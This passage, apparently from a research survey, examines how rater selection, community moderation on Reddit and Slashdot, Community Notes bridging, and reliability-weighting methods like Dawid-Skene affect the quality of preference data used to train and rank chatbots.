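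Participants mostly agreed that chatbots should be factual, fluent and helpful, giving these qualities average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were much more divided on whether a chatbot should reflect their values. The average score for that was 54, with a standard deviation of 26.

The ranking of chatbots also depended on where people came from. The model llama-7b placed seven positions lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, and mistral-7b placed seven positions higher among those from Africa. Part of these shifts may be due to chance, since the UK and US groups made up about 600 of the 1,500 participants, leaving roughly 900 for the rest of the world. Even when Kirk and colleagues drew 100 people at random from the whole dataset, the ranking was noisy and the top ten models differed little.

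Participants had also raised different subjects, so not all of the variation in their ratings came from their values. The researchers looked for groups of people who had asked the same thing, such as seven religious and seven irreligious participants who had asked whether God exists. Individual preferences still differed within such groups.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, used a fixed set of questions and answers. They surveyed nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of five countries (the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India) through the polling company YouGov. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as one for a funny wedding toast, and chose among four answers to each, usually in a local language. Three of the four answers expressed different values. For instance, one might be more religious and traditional,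 one more secular, and one balanced between the two.

The range of preferences was very similar in all five countries, but people within each country differed widely. For everyday requests, knowing a rater's country would therefore do little to predict which values they wanted an answer to express. The value scales came from research based on the World Values Survey, in which countries differ considerably, but that survey covers subjects such as God, abortion and national pride. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their own everyday topics made countries look more alike. PRISM's participants discussed more controversial subjects, which may help explain why regional differences appeared there.

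Some of the variation within countries must also be chance. Only about 14 of the 20 requests concerned the two main value scales, or about seven per scale if evenly divided. Someone who chose at random among the three answers would score below 0.35 or above 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 about a third of the time, and might seem to have definite values.

People sometimes choose against their own strong opinions. In an online test that Chen and colleagues analyzed, more than 11,000 people looked at 50 pictures, about half of them made by AI, and could name a favourite. Among people with the most negative opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI picture, compared with 60% of those with the most positive opinion. The difference is fairly small partly because people often couldn't tell which pictures AI had made. In every opinion group, at least a third chose an AI picture they believed was human work.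 Raters' values can affect their labels only if they can recognize what they care about.

### When the answers are too alike

The effect of raters' values also depends on whether the available answers differ. Zhang and colleagues found that 21 language models mostly gave answers that expressed secular values and emphasized self-expression. In 60% to 80% of cases, four answers from one of these models included none that expressed traditional values, or none that put security first, so a rater who wanted such an answer could not choose one.

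To see how this affects training, the researchers had an AI judge choose answers to PRISM's prompts as if it consistently held one set of values. Models trained on its choices among ordinary answers expressed those values more strongly than the original models only about half the time, as expected by chance. When the judge chose among answers that a model had written to reflect diverse values, the figure rose to 70–90%. A company that recruited raters with different values but kept showing them similar answers might therefore see little change in its model.

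The Community Alignment dataset uses such varied answers. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries, including smaller groups balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and raters explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, which should make it easier to tell careless raters from those with unusual preferences.

Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains 169,352 comparisons from 115 people, 28 of whom made most of the comparisons. It doesn't record who made each choice, so researchers can't tell whether a pattern comes from the whole group or a few busy raters. On the French site compar:IA, Termignon and colleagues keep only short-term session codes, so they can't follow a voter over time either.

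### Changing only the number, or only the people

The comparisons of experts and laypeople show how judgments of the same texts change with the raters. The groups differed in size, but size alone doesn't raise or lower a group's average rating. These studies therefore test the effect of a pool's make-up, but they can't show what happens as a single pool grows.

Kirk and colleagues tested size and composition separately. To test size, they repeatedly drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from the UK and US samples and found the chatbot that each group rated highest. They calculated how well that chatbot would suit the whole sample, using either its average rating or how often people would choose it. Larger groups were less likely to pick a chatbot that suited the whole sample poorly.

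The researchers next kept the group size at 100 but made each group all male, all white or all aged 45 and over. In the US sample, all-male groups chose chatbots that suited the population less well than those chosen by mixed groups. All-white groups chose chatbots that suited the population as a whole slightly better than the mixed groups' choices did, but suited non-white people less well, which an average over everyone would have hidden.

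No chatbot suited everyone. If each American were shown the most popular chatbot and three others picked at random, 45% would like it best, compared with 25% if all the chatbots were equally popular.

This is the clearest evidence that size and composition have different effects, but the experiment was limited. The groups chose among finished chatbots, whereas a company would use the ratings to train one, and no group had more than 100 people. Surveying thousands of men could have identified the men's favourite more reliably, but it wouldn't have made that chatbot suit women any better.

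## Which moderation remedies work in voting communities?

A voting site can't hire a balanced panel of voters, but its operators can remove posts, limit how many votes each member can cast, ask voters for a reason or change how votes are combined. Studies of these remedies often measure conduct, such as whether members follow the rules. Those measures don't show whether a remedy addresses the complaint that posts get shallower as a forum grows, because that can happen even when members follow the rules.

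### Rules and removals

For *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, Kiene and colleagues interviewed participants in r/NoSleep, a horror-story forum that coped well with a flood of newcomers. The researchers credited its success to leaders who enforced the rules consistently, ordinary members who helped moderate, and software that supported the rules, including the voting system. Interviewees said the report button and votes made it easy to deal with disruptive people.

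Interviews can show how a forum coped, but not what would have happened with weaker enforcement. People who left because they disliked the changes were probably less likely to take part.

Lin and colleagues measured moderation in the ten forums that became defaults, including r/NoSleep. They counted a month as heavily moderated if more than about 10.4% of its comments were later deleted, which was true of a quarter of all months. In those months the average comment scored 0.61 points higher, about twice the long-term gain that followed the forums' growth. The estimated effect on complaints was not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract says strong moderation kept them low. Heavy moderation also made no significant difference to how generic a forum's topics were.

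In the Community Data Science Collective's *Testing Our Theories About Surviving an "Eternal September"*, the r/NoSleep researchers welcomed these results as a sign that their explanation applied to other forums. However, nobody assigned heavy moderation at random. Moderators may have deleted more comments in months when a popular post drew a crowd, and that crowd would also have cast more upvotes. If the average score excluded deleted comments, removing unpopular ones would also have raised it, even if people voted no differently.

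There is stronger evidence for posting the rules where newcomers will see them. In a 2019 experiment on the subreddit r/science, Matias displayed a reminder of the rules in randomly chosen discussions. According to *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions*, discussions with the reminder were 70% more likely to attract comments from newcomers, and rule-following improved by 8%. Because the assignment was random, the reminder very likely caused both changes.

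Community rules usually cover conduct, but those on r/science also cover the substance of comments. Marsh (2016), in *People seem to really enjoy the mix of humour and intelligence*, compared the rules of r/science and r/askscience, where people ask experts questions. Both communities asked members to be specific, stay on topic and use peer-reviewed research where possible, and both strongly discouraged jokes. Following these rules does not guarantee that a comment is correct or interesting.

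The ban on jokes is a direct response to the complaint that jokes push out substance. Marsh read the discussions in which members and moderators debated the ban, and most comments that addressed the rule supported it. Many people thought an occasional joke improved a conversation, but they worried that upvoted jokes would rise to the top of the page and bury the information readers had come for.

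Marsh found a little evidence that jokes win approval easily. On a popular science page on Facebook, 24 humorous posts from March 2015 averaged 128,000 likes, compared with 95,000 for all posts that month, and drew slightly shorter comments. But Marsh did not test whether banning jokes made Reddit discussions more informative.

Reminders don't work everywhere. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, showed 4,081 people one of seven messages, or none, as they entered an imitation newsfeed. The messages appealed to things like social norms, empathy and reputation, and none significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful posts. The r/science reminder may have worked better because it described the rules of one forum, where moderators enforced them.

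Enforcement takes more work in larger forums. Bhattacharya, Yoon and Youn (2024), in *Unveiling Scaling Laws in the Regulatory Functions of Reddit*, compared 2,828 subreddits using data from 2015 to 2020. Comment removals grew roughly as the number of active users to the power 1.18, so a subreddit with ten times as many active users had about 15 times as many removals. It also had about 13 times as many comments, so removals per comment rose by only about 15%. Most of the extra work came from members writing more, not from a larger share of bad comments.

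The same paper reports a trade-off between stricter moderation and number of comments, but the evidence for it is weak. After the researchers adjusted for size, subreddits with more removals tended to have more comments, perhaps because contentious subjects produce both. The trade-off appeared only when they split the data into two patterns. In the first, comments, removals and automated moderation all rose together. The method makes the second pattern mathematically independent of the first, so at least one of the three had to decrease in the second.

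Members may accept strict moderation if they think it protects quality. In the surveys reported in *Improving Online Community Governance at Web Scale* (Weld, 2025), Reddit communities most often rated content quality as their most important value, and generally put size and democracy near the bottom. Members also spoke more favourably of their moderators in communities where moderators had lighter workloads. This is a reason to recruit more moderators as a forum grows, although well-run forums may give their moderators less to do.

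### Five votes at a time

Slashdot, a technology news site, let thousands of readers moderate comments but limited what each could do. In a 2000 FAQ answer about whether the comments were getting worse, its operator, who posted as CmdrTaco, wrote that a more popular site attracts more troublemakers and that the moderation system was there to limit their noise.

*Slashdot Moderation* (CmdrTaco, 1999) describes how the site's moderation system grew in stages. At first the staff deleted annoying comments themselves. When they could no longer keep up, CmdrTaco picked about 25 people who could raise or lower a comment's score. Later 400 more joined, chosen because the original moderators had rated their comments highly. Several dozen of them quickly lost the power for abusing it. After that, almost any regular reader could become a moderator for a few days at a time.

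As the number of moderators rose, CmdrTaco cut the points each received from hundreds to dozens, and then to five. Points expire after three days, so people can't save them for a subject where they want to push their side. Moderators can't vote in discussions they post in. The software bars the newest few thousand accounts from moderating, along with people who read the site unusually often or rarely and people whose comments have mostly been voted down. Because new accounts are barred, a sudden crowd of newcomers couldn't start voting on the day it arrived.

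Slashdot scores run only from −1 to 5, which limits the effect of popularity. On Reddit, a joke that 2,000 people like can finish far ahead of an explanation that 50 people like, while on Slashdot both can reach the maximum of 5.

Moderators also give a reason for each vote by choosing a word from a list. Words like "Informative", "Insightful" and "Funny" add a point, while words like "Offtopic" and "Flamebait" subtract one. According to Slashdot's *Moderation and Metamoderation*, "Overrated" is for comments that several people have voted up too far, such as a knock-knock joke with a score of 5. Readers who don't want jokes can set their preferences to favour comments that moderators have called "Insightful".

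For a time, Slashdot also treated jokes differently when it assessed authors. Each member has a record called karma, which helps determine who may moderate. A June 2003 entry in the old FAQ says that "Funny" votes don't improve karma, because "You have to be smart, not just a smart-ass." Slashdot seems to have dropped this rule, as its *Karma, Thresholds, Abuse, etc* now lists funny comments among the ways to improve karma.

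Under the old rule, a joke could still reach the top of the page, but it didn't help its author qualify as a moderator. This would have made it harder for a taste for jokes to spread from commenters to moderators. Neither FAQ reports whether the rule changed how many jokes people posted or how well those jokes scored.

### Who checks the moderators?

Slashdot has a second layer of review called metamoderation. Members with older accounts see randomly selected votes, with the comments they apply to, and mark each vote as fair or unfair. Moderators whose votes are often marked unfair can lose their access.

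Lampe and Resnick (2004), in *Slash(dot) and Burn*, analyzed Slashdot's logs for June and July 2003, when 24,069 people moderated, typically casting seven votes each. Nobody outside the staff cast more than 164. The limit on votes therefore spread judgment far more widely than in HH-RLHF, where a few busy raters made most of the comparisons.

Reviewers agreed with 92% of the votes they checked, including 94% of upward votes and 77% of downward ones. The overall figure probably overstates how often moderators were right, because a reviewer who clicked "fair" every time without reading would count as agreeing, and because reviewers saw the moderator's reason before giving their own opinion. Still, the lower figure for downward votes suggests that many reviewers were paying attention.

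Slashdot gave votes to thousands of ordinary members, and reviewers judged those votes fair about as often as the editors' votes. In April 2003, the site reported that reviewers considered 95.1% of members' upward votes fair, compared with 94.7% of editors'. For downward votes, the figures were 79.1% for members and 83.6% for editors. The reviewers were other members, however, and members who share a taste for jokes or a mistaken belief would also approve of each other's votes.

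The system was much worse at correcting mistakes. A review could count against a moderator, but it didn't change the comment's score. Another moderator had to vote the other way to do that. When at least two-thirds of reviewers considered a vote unfair, another moderator reversed it only 34% of the time for upward votes and 40% for downward votes.

People corrected unfair votes least often on the comments that fewest people would see. Somebody reversed an unfair downward vote 57% of the time if it left the comment with a score of 4, but only 25% of the time if it left the comment at −1. Many readers hide low-scoring comments, and moderators can do the same.

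Good comments also took a long time to reach a high score. Half of the comments that reached a score of 4 took at least 148 minutes, while a typical discussion received half its comments within 174 minutes. Moderators voted on 59% of the earliest fifth of comments in a discussion but only 7% of the last fifth. Late comments may have been less original, but differences in quality probably don't explain the whole gap. Even the late comments that received a vote typically got their first one after 288 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for early comments.

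Lampe and Resnick point out that giving early votes more weight could help a site identify good comments sooner, but would also give early voters more power to cause mistakes. They suggest showing moderators each new comment until enough people have seen it. This method is closer to how companies collect preference data, where the platform, not the rater, usually decides which answers need a judgment.

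These results are good evidence that thousands of volunteers can share the work of moderation and mostly accept each other's decisions. They are weaker evidence about whether the best comments got the highest scores, because reviewers judged votes by the community's own standards, and Lampe and Resnick did not analyze jokes separately from informative comments.

### The same rules on a smaller site

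Barrapunto, a Spanish counterpart of Slashdot, used a similar system with far fewer members. *Barrapunto vs. Slashdot* (Navarro and Simon, 2008) compared two months of activity on each site.

| | Barrapunto | Slashdot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 34,070 | 1,120,000 |
| Moderators | 599 (1.8% of users) | 24,069 (2.1% of users) |
| Comments on a typical story | 21 | 257 |
| Comments that received a vote | 18% | 28% |
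| Share of those with more than one vote | 61% | 52% |
| Share of those with votes in both directions | 10% | 15% |

Growth does not appear to have overwhelmed this kind of moderation. Users voted on a larger share of comments on the larger site, even though its stories attracted about 12 times as many comments. About the same proportion of users moderated on both sites, so the number of moderators had kept pace with membership.

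Moderators disagreed more on Slashdot, the larger site, than on Barrapunto. Among comments with more than one vote, about 29% received both upward and downward votes on Slashdot, compared with 16% on Barrapunto. A larger pool may contain a wider range of opinions, but the sites also differed in language and culture, and the Slashdot figures came from 2003, several years before the Barrapunto figures. A comparison of two sites can't separate these possible causes.

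Navarro and Simon also concluded that Barrapunto's moderators were more active, because they averaged 8.8 votes each compared with 7 on Slashdot. But Lampe and Resnick give 7 as Slashdot's median and 13 as its mean. If the Barrapunto figure is a mean, Slashdot's moderators were more active.

### How votes change later posts

Votes sort existing posts, and they may also influence what people write next. If newcomers learn from downvotes, a large community could correct them without much help from moderators. Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014) tested this in *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, using 42 million comments and about 140 million votes from four news sites, including CNN.

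The researchers paired a well-received comment with a badly received one of almost the same estimated quality, choosing commenters with similar records of posts and votes. To estimate quality, they used a model that predicted a comment's share of upvotes from its words alone. They then examined each commenter's next three comments.

The estimated quality of downvoted authors' comments fell, while upvotes had no consistent effect on quality. Downvoted authors also posted about 30% more often than before, upvoted authors about 20% more often, and authors who received no votes about 15% less often. In the week after a bad reception, people also downvoted others more. Cheng and colleagues suggest that ignoring unwanted comments may work better than downvoting them.

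The conclusion depends on how well the model measured quality. When people rated 171 comments as good or bad without seeing who wrote them, the model's scores explained only a quarter of the variation in their ratings. Two comments that the model scored equally may therefore have differed in ways that voters noticed, such as one being false or unfair.

Another possible problem is that a weak writer occasionally produces a good comment, and their next three would probably be worse even if nobody had voted on it. Matching writers by their past votes reduces this problem but may not remove it. The finding is a good reason not to assume that downvotes improve people's writing, but it is weaker evidence that they make it worse.

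Upvotes had more encouraging effects on Reddit. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2024) studied 11 million posts from 100 subreddits in 2020. It compared users whose posts scored in the top quarter of a subreddit with similar users whose posts scored in the bottom half, and followed both groups for two weeks.

The successful authors' later posts scored 57% higher than expected from the comparison. Scores vary so much that this is a small effect (0.14 standard deviations). The authors also posted 2.2% more per day, and moderators removed 2.6% fewer of their posts per day. The effects on posting and removals were stronger for people with newer accounts, so upvoting a newcomer's good post may be an easy way to encourage them.

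However, some of the difference may come from the comparison group. Authors with low scores may have become discouraged or, if the findings from the news sites apply, started to write worse posts. The study can't separate the effect of rewarding one group from the effect of disappointing the other.

Lambert and colleagues also did not examine what the posts contained. If voters reward jokes, an author who learns from votes may write more jokes and score higher, which the researchers would count as an improvement in quality. Reinforcement learning can affect a chatbot in much the same way. How well upvotes work as a remedy therefore depends on the voters' taste.

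### Approval from both sides

Bridging is a way to rank items by approval from people who usually disagree, instead of by total approval. The social network X uses it for Community Notes, which are short corrections or explanations that users write about other people's posts. Other users rate each note's helpfulness, and X shows a note to everyone only if it passes a threshold set by a formula. In its basic form, the formula predicts each rating as

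rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The rater term is high for people who find most notes helpful. The product at the end of the formula is positive when a note matches the rater's viewpoint and negative when it clashes with it. The note term is the approval left over after accounting for the other terms, and it largely determines whether X shows the note. A program estimates the viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, so nobody has to state their politics.

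Suppose 80 of 100 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and the other 20 have a viewpoint of −1. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The overall mean is 0.5 and every rater term is zero.

| | Larger camp finds it helpful | Smaller camp finds it helpful | Total approval | Note's viewpoint | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Note B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0 | 0.15 |

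Note A wins a simple vote, but Note B wins under bridging. For Note A, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for the larger camp and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 for the smaller one. The viewpoint term therefore explains all of Note A's success, and its note term is zero.

This could protect a site against one effect of growth. If another 900 people join the larger camp and rate like its existing members, Note A's total approval rises from 74% to about 88%, but its note term stays at zero. This result assumes the viewpoints stay fixed at +1 and −1. In practice the program estimates them from the ratings, so a very lopsided pool could move the estimated midpoint towards the larger camp and weaken the protection.

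Bridging can't correct a mistake that both camps share. If a confident but false note persuades 80% of each camp, its note term is 0.3, twice that of Note B. A joke that everyone enjoys would also score high. Bridging helps when newcomers differ from existing members in viewpoint, but not when people in every camp skim or favour what is easy to judge.

An accurate note can also fail to appear because one side rejects it. If Note A is true, the site would be withholding a correction that most raters considered helpful. Most notes proposed on X have never qualified to appear, which leaves many misleading posts without a note.

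Requiring ratings from both camps also delays notes. Suppose a site requires at least five ratings from each camp. If the camps are equally active, it will need about 12 ratings on average, but if only one rater in ten belongs to the smaller camp, it will need about 50. A note that arrives after most people have seen the post can do little for them. Even on Slashdot, which didn't require agreement between opposing camps, the best comments often rose only after half the discussion was over.

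## Which ways of choosing and weighting raters improve preference data?

Unlike a forum's operators, a company that buys preference data can test people before hiring them, give some raters' judgments more weight, reword the question, or pay people to judge the same answers twice. The most useful studies of these methods train an assistant on the resulting data and check whether its answers get better. Many studies report only that raters agreed more often, which can also happen when raters learn the same mistake.

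### Screening and training

To train InstructGPT, its 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, favoring applicants who often agreed with its researchers about which answers were better and which texts were sensitive. Raters who hadn't been screened this way later preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did. The screened raters' preferences were therefore not peculiar to them, but this doesn't show that screening improved the model. Testing that would require comparing InstructGPT with a version trained on unscreened raters' labels.

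For Nvidia's *HelpSteer* dataset (2023), raters took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers, and then one person rated each answer. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter procedure with about 1,000 raters. At least three people rated each answer, and two more joined if the first three disagreed strongly. The team kept the three ratings that agreed most, and the vendor removed people who often disagreed with the others. The team also clarified its instructions during the project. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by a version of kappa, rose from 0.47 to 0.71, and then to 0.79 after the team dropped about a tenth of the samples because the raters were still far apart.

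Some of that rise in agreement would occur even if raters chose at random. If five people flip coins to choose between two answers, at least three will always pick the same one, so keeping three matching votes would produce perfect agreement.

The reward models trained on these ratings are a better test. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on each of four datasets and compared the resulting reward models on RewardBench. HelpSteer2 gave 88.8% accuracy, OpenAssistant 79.1%, HH-RLHF 73.9% and the original HelpSteer 66.1%. HelpSteer2 has only about 10,000 pairs of answers. However, its prompts and answers also differed from those in the other datasets, so its lead can't all be attributed to the raters. The original HelpSteer came last even though its raters took a training course, so a course alone doesn't guarantee good data. HelpSteer2's stricter procedure was also expensive, because the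 developers and the vendor discarded about half of the ratings they collected.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, went further and trained assistants. Their dataset drew on more than 6,400 raters, who needed a relevant degree to judge science answers, software experience to judge code, and fluency to judge answers in other languages. Llama 3.3 70B scored 62.4 on ArenaHard before this training and 87.0 after training with a reward model built from the English-language ratings. Training with an older Nvidia reward model raised the score to 80.7, but that reward model had started from an earlier version of Llama, so the 6.3-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of the new ratings.

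In the same experiment, a reward model trained on the multilingual ratings had a much weaker length bias. When the wrong answer was padded, its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 78.3%, while the English model's fell from 84.6% to 59.8%. Yet the assistant trained with the multilingual model scored only 69.8 on ArenaHard. The English ratings may have suited the test's prompts better, or the language model that judges ArenaHard may favor long answers. If so, a developer who relied on that test would choose the reward model with the stronger length bias.

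### What trained researchers reward

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, restricted who could vote in an arena for questions about scientific literature. The 102 researchers who cast its first 20,832 votes had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had an hour of training. Two researchers from similar fields agreed on 82% of a sample of comparisons. People who judged their own comparisons again at least two weeks later repeated 94% of their votes.

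SciArena's raters also rewarded different things from ordinary voters. In Search Arena, irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as relevant ones. In SciArena, citations that supported the claim had a weight of 0.155, while citations that were irrelevant or contradicted the claim had a weight of −0.154. Length had a weight of 0.141 in SciArena, compared with 0.25 in Chatbot Arena and 0.33 in Search Arena.

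Expertise probably explains part of this difference, especially for citations, but the answers were different too. SciArena removed headings, bold type and lists, and gave both models the same retrieved passages, so raters had fewer surface cues to influence them. Showing the same answers to ordinary Arena voters would separate the two causes. Zhao and colleagues used the votes to rank models, so the study doesn't show whether training on the votes would produce a better assistant.

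SciArena later accepted votes from the wider research community. Its organizers checked 133 of these votes and considered 74% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 9% wrong. This suggests that a specialist site can attract competent volunteers without testing each one, although the organizers were checking their own platform.

### Estimating who is reliable

A company can also estimate raters' reliability from their votes, without an answer key. The standard method comes from a 1979 paper by Philip Dawid and Allan Skene. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal judge the same 400 pairs of answers. Ana is right 95% of the time, the other two are right 65% of the time, and their errors are independent. The company sees only that all three agree on 163 pairs, Ana alone disagrees on 55, Ben alone on 91 and Cal alone on 91.

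1. **Guess the true labels.** The program starts with the majority's choice on each pair.
2. **Estimate each rater's error rate.** Ana matches the majority on 345 pairs (86%), and Ben and Cal match it on 309 each (77%).
3. **Reweight the votes.** A rater who is right with probability *p* gets a weight of ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 1.84 for Ana and 1.22 for each of the others. Ben and Cal together still outweigh Ana, but the program now gives her a 35% chance of being right when she disagrees with both.
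4. **Repeat.** The program estimates the error rates again, using these probabilities in place of firm labels. Ana's chance rises to 45%, then to just under 50%, and in the fourth round to 52%, so the program starts taking her side.

After many more rounds, the estimates settle at 95% for Ana and 65% for Ben and Cal. The final labels are right on 380 pairs, compared with about 342 for a simple majority vote.

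The full method estimates a table of errors for each rater instead of a single error rate, so it can learn that a rater calls too many ties but is reliable when they pick a winner. In simulated votes reported in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), the full method beat majority voting by six to seven percentage points. A simpler rule with one reliability figure per rater barely improved on majority voting. When the simulation had no adversarial raters, the full method's advantage shrank to about three points.

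### When most raters share the mistake

Now suppose that Ben and Cal always choose the longer answer, and that the longer answer is better in 200 of the 400 pairs. Ana is still right 95% of the time, whichever answer is longer. Ben and Cal form the majority on every pair, so the program initially estimates their accuracy at 100%. Ana matches them on exactly half the pairs, so it estimates her accuracy at 50%, which is no better than chance, and gives her vote a weight of zero.

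Repeating the steps changes nothing. The program scores two raters as flawless and one as useless, and its labels are right half the time. Ana's votes alone would have been right on 380 pairs. The method finds the raters who best predict the group's shared judgment, and these are the most accurate raters only if the group's members don't tend to make the same errors.

The company could catch this by including some pairs with known answers, such as a short correct reply next to a long false one. Ana would pass and the other two would fail. But someone has to prepare those pairs, and the developer has to suspect a bias before testing for it.

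### Does weighting improve the trained model?

Weighting raters helps most when nobody has screened the pool. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, used about 250,000 judgments of which of two faces was older, so they could check the results against people's real ages. Their model multiplies the gap in strength in the Bradley-Terry formula by each rater's competence, which is 1 for an ideal rater, 0 for one who clicks at random and −1 for one who reverses every answer.

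The organizers of that dataset had already removed workers who failed obvious comparisons, and estimating raters' competence raised accuracy only from 79.01% to 79.21%. When the researchers added enough fake raters to make up 44% of the pool, the ordinary formula became much less accurate, while the methods that estimated competence lost far less accuracy. Screening and weighting therefore partly substitute for each other. Weighting is also less reliable when each person casts few votes, because those votes give little evidence of the person's competence.

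Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, tested assistants trained on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. They applied Dawid and Skene's method to the dataset, dropped the pairs it classified as ties, and gave more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. They trained the assistants with direct preference optimization, which adjusts an assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

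| Training of Llama 3 8B | ArenaHard win rate |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 36.9% |
| All raters count equally | 43.7% |
| Same, without the pairs raters felt least sure about | 45.2% |
| Extra weight for agreement, but no reliability estimates | 42.5% |
| Reliability estimates, but no extra weight for agreement | 45.4% |
| Both | 46.6% |

The full method gained 2.9 points over weighting all raters equally. A much simpler step, dropping the pairs that raters felt unsure about, achieved about half of that gain. The full method also discards many contested pairs, since it classified 29% as ties, compared with 12% under equal weighting. Some of its benefit may therefore come from removing these pairs.

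Results for other setups were mixed. With Qwen2.5 7B, another small model, the same training lowered the score from 78.2% to 77.1%. Across two models, two datasets and three training methods, reliability weighting raised the ArenaHard score in ten of the twelve combinations, and four of those gains were statistically significant.

One of the two datasets, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in an item's list to stand in for the rater, as though the first rating of every item came from the same person. They found systematic differences between positions, but gains on this dataset are poor evidence that the method works by identifying reliable people.

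Dawid and Skene's method needs several raters per item, which many preference datasets don't have. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, get around this by comparing each label with the prediction of the assistant in training. If a rater has an estimated reliability of *η* and the assistant gives the rater's choice a probability of *p*, the chance that the label is correct is

*w* = *pη* / (*pη* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *η*))

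If a rater is 80% reliable and the assistant gives the rater's choice 30%, *w* is 63%. If the assistant gives it 5%, *w* drops to 17%, and training pushes mostly towards the answer the rater rejected. The method improved win rates on AlpacaEval 2, another test with an AI judge, by up to 7 points.

The program starts by assuming that every rater is right at least half the time, and the proof that it finds raters' true reliability assumes that the assistant's predictions already match people's real preferences. If most raters favor long answers, the assistant will learn to predict that preference, and the program will then rate people who don't share it as less reliable.

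### Asking a different question

Reweighting can't recover information that raters never gave. Someone who prefers an answer because it is friendly and someone who prefers it because it is correct record the same choice. For the first two HelpSteer datasets, Nvidia therefore asked for separate ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model that has to predict verbosity separately is more likely to learn that long answers aren't necessarily good.

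However, raters may not score each scale independently. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness was 0.94. Perhaps incorrect answers are rarely helpful, or perhaps a rater's overall impression influences both scores. The crowdworkers who marked off-topic answers as less factual seem to have let their judgment of relevance affect their factuality scores. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was only 0.06, down from 0.26 in the original HelpSteer. This drop is encouraging, but the answers changed along with the raters and instructions, so any of these could have contributed to it.

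A written rubric turns the rating question into a list of checks. For a letter asking a landlord to return a deposit, the checks might include whether the letter states the amount owed and cites the right law. A rater who has to tick "cites the right law" has a reason to look up the law. In the error-marking study by Hosking and colleagues, workers gave mistakes more weight in their overall scores when they had to look for them first.

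Instructions can also steer raters away from what a developer cares about. Wang and colleagues told the programmers who rated code for HelpSteer3 to consider comments and style as well as whether the code worked. In one test, a reward model trained only on their ratings picked the correct program 65.5% of the time, slightly less often than a model trained only on the dataset's science ratings (68.5%). The researchers suggest this was because the test counted only correctness.

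Rubrics take up experts' time, and people can't write down everything they value. Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria captured community voters' preferences less well than the choices of expert editors and juries. Rubrics are therefore safer for tasks with a correct answer, such as a tax calculation, than for matters of taste, such as ranking wedding toasts.

Even with a good question, raters will miss some errors unless they can test the answer. BigCodeArena runs the two models' programs for voters and shows the results only when both have finished, so that voters don't favor the faster model. Zhuo and colleagues also had 15 AI judges predict the human votes, and 13 did better when they could see logs or screenshots of the running programs. GPT-4o improved from 54.6% to 63.8%, but InternVL3-78B, an open model, fell from 57.3% to 46.8%.

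This study directly compared judging with and without the results, but its judges were AI models rather than people. The human voters had also seen the programs run, so a judge with screenshots might predict their votes better because it saw the same attractive page. To show that running code makes people's votes more accurate, researchers would have to check the votes against something else, such as hidden tests of the programs.

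### Removing bad items and tracking drift

Votes on some prompts are of little use to a developer, whoever the raters are. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 135,634 Arena votes from 2025 and found more than 1,000 prompts that were only a greeting, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner for 79% of these, compared with 72.5% across the whole dataset, although the answers to greetings often barely differed. Greetings are easy to remove, but doing so would change little because they make up less than 1% of the votes. The choice of prompts matters more, since about 30% of all prompts concerned software and AI and the models' ranks varied between topics.

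Unchanged items can also help measure changes in the raters. Chen and colleagues found that Arena's voters increasingly rejected both answers from models that hadn't changed. A site can correct for this by keeping some pairs of unchanged models in circulation as a reference. If the share of "both are bad" votes rises by 7 percentage points for a model and by 6 for the reference pairs, only 1 point of the rise needs an explanation specific to that model.

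Chen and colleagues tested the correction on 18 frequently judged models. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift using only pairs without that model, then subtracted it from the votes on the model's own pairs. The correction reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. It also reduced the number of models that seemed to be getting significantly worse from 17 to three.

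That is strong evidence that reference pairs can remove a drift in standards that affects all models. They can't remove a constant bias, such as a taste for long answers that was equally strong in both years, because it produces no drift. Unchanged models still receive new prompts, so Chen and colleagues recommend saved answers to fixed prompts as a stricter reference. This requires a steady supply of votes on old answers.

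A site's operators may not want to remove all of the drift, however. If users now need more from an assistant, harsher votes accurately measure their satisfaction, so the researchers advise reporting both the raw and corrected figures.

### Who gets filtered out?

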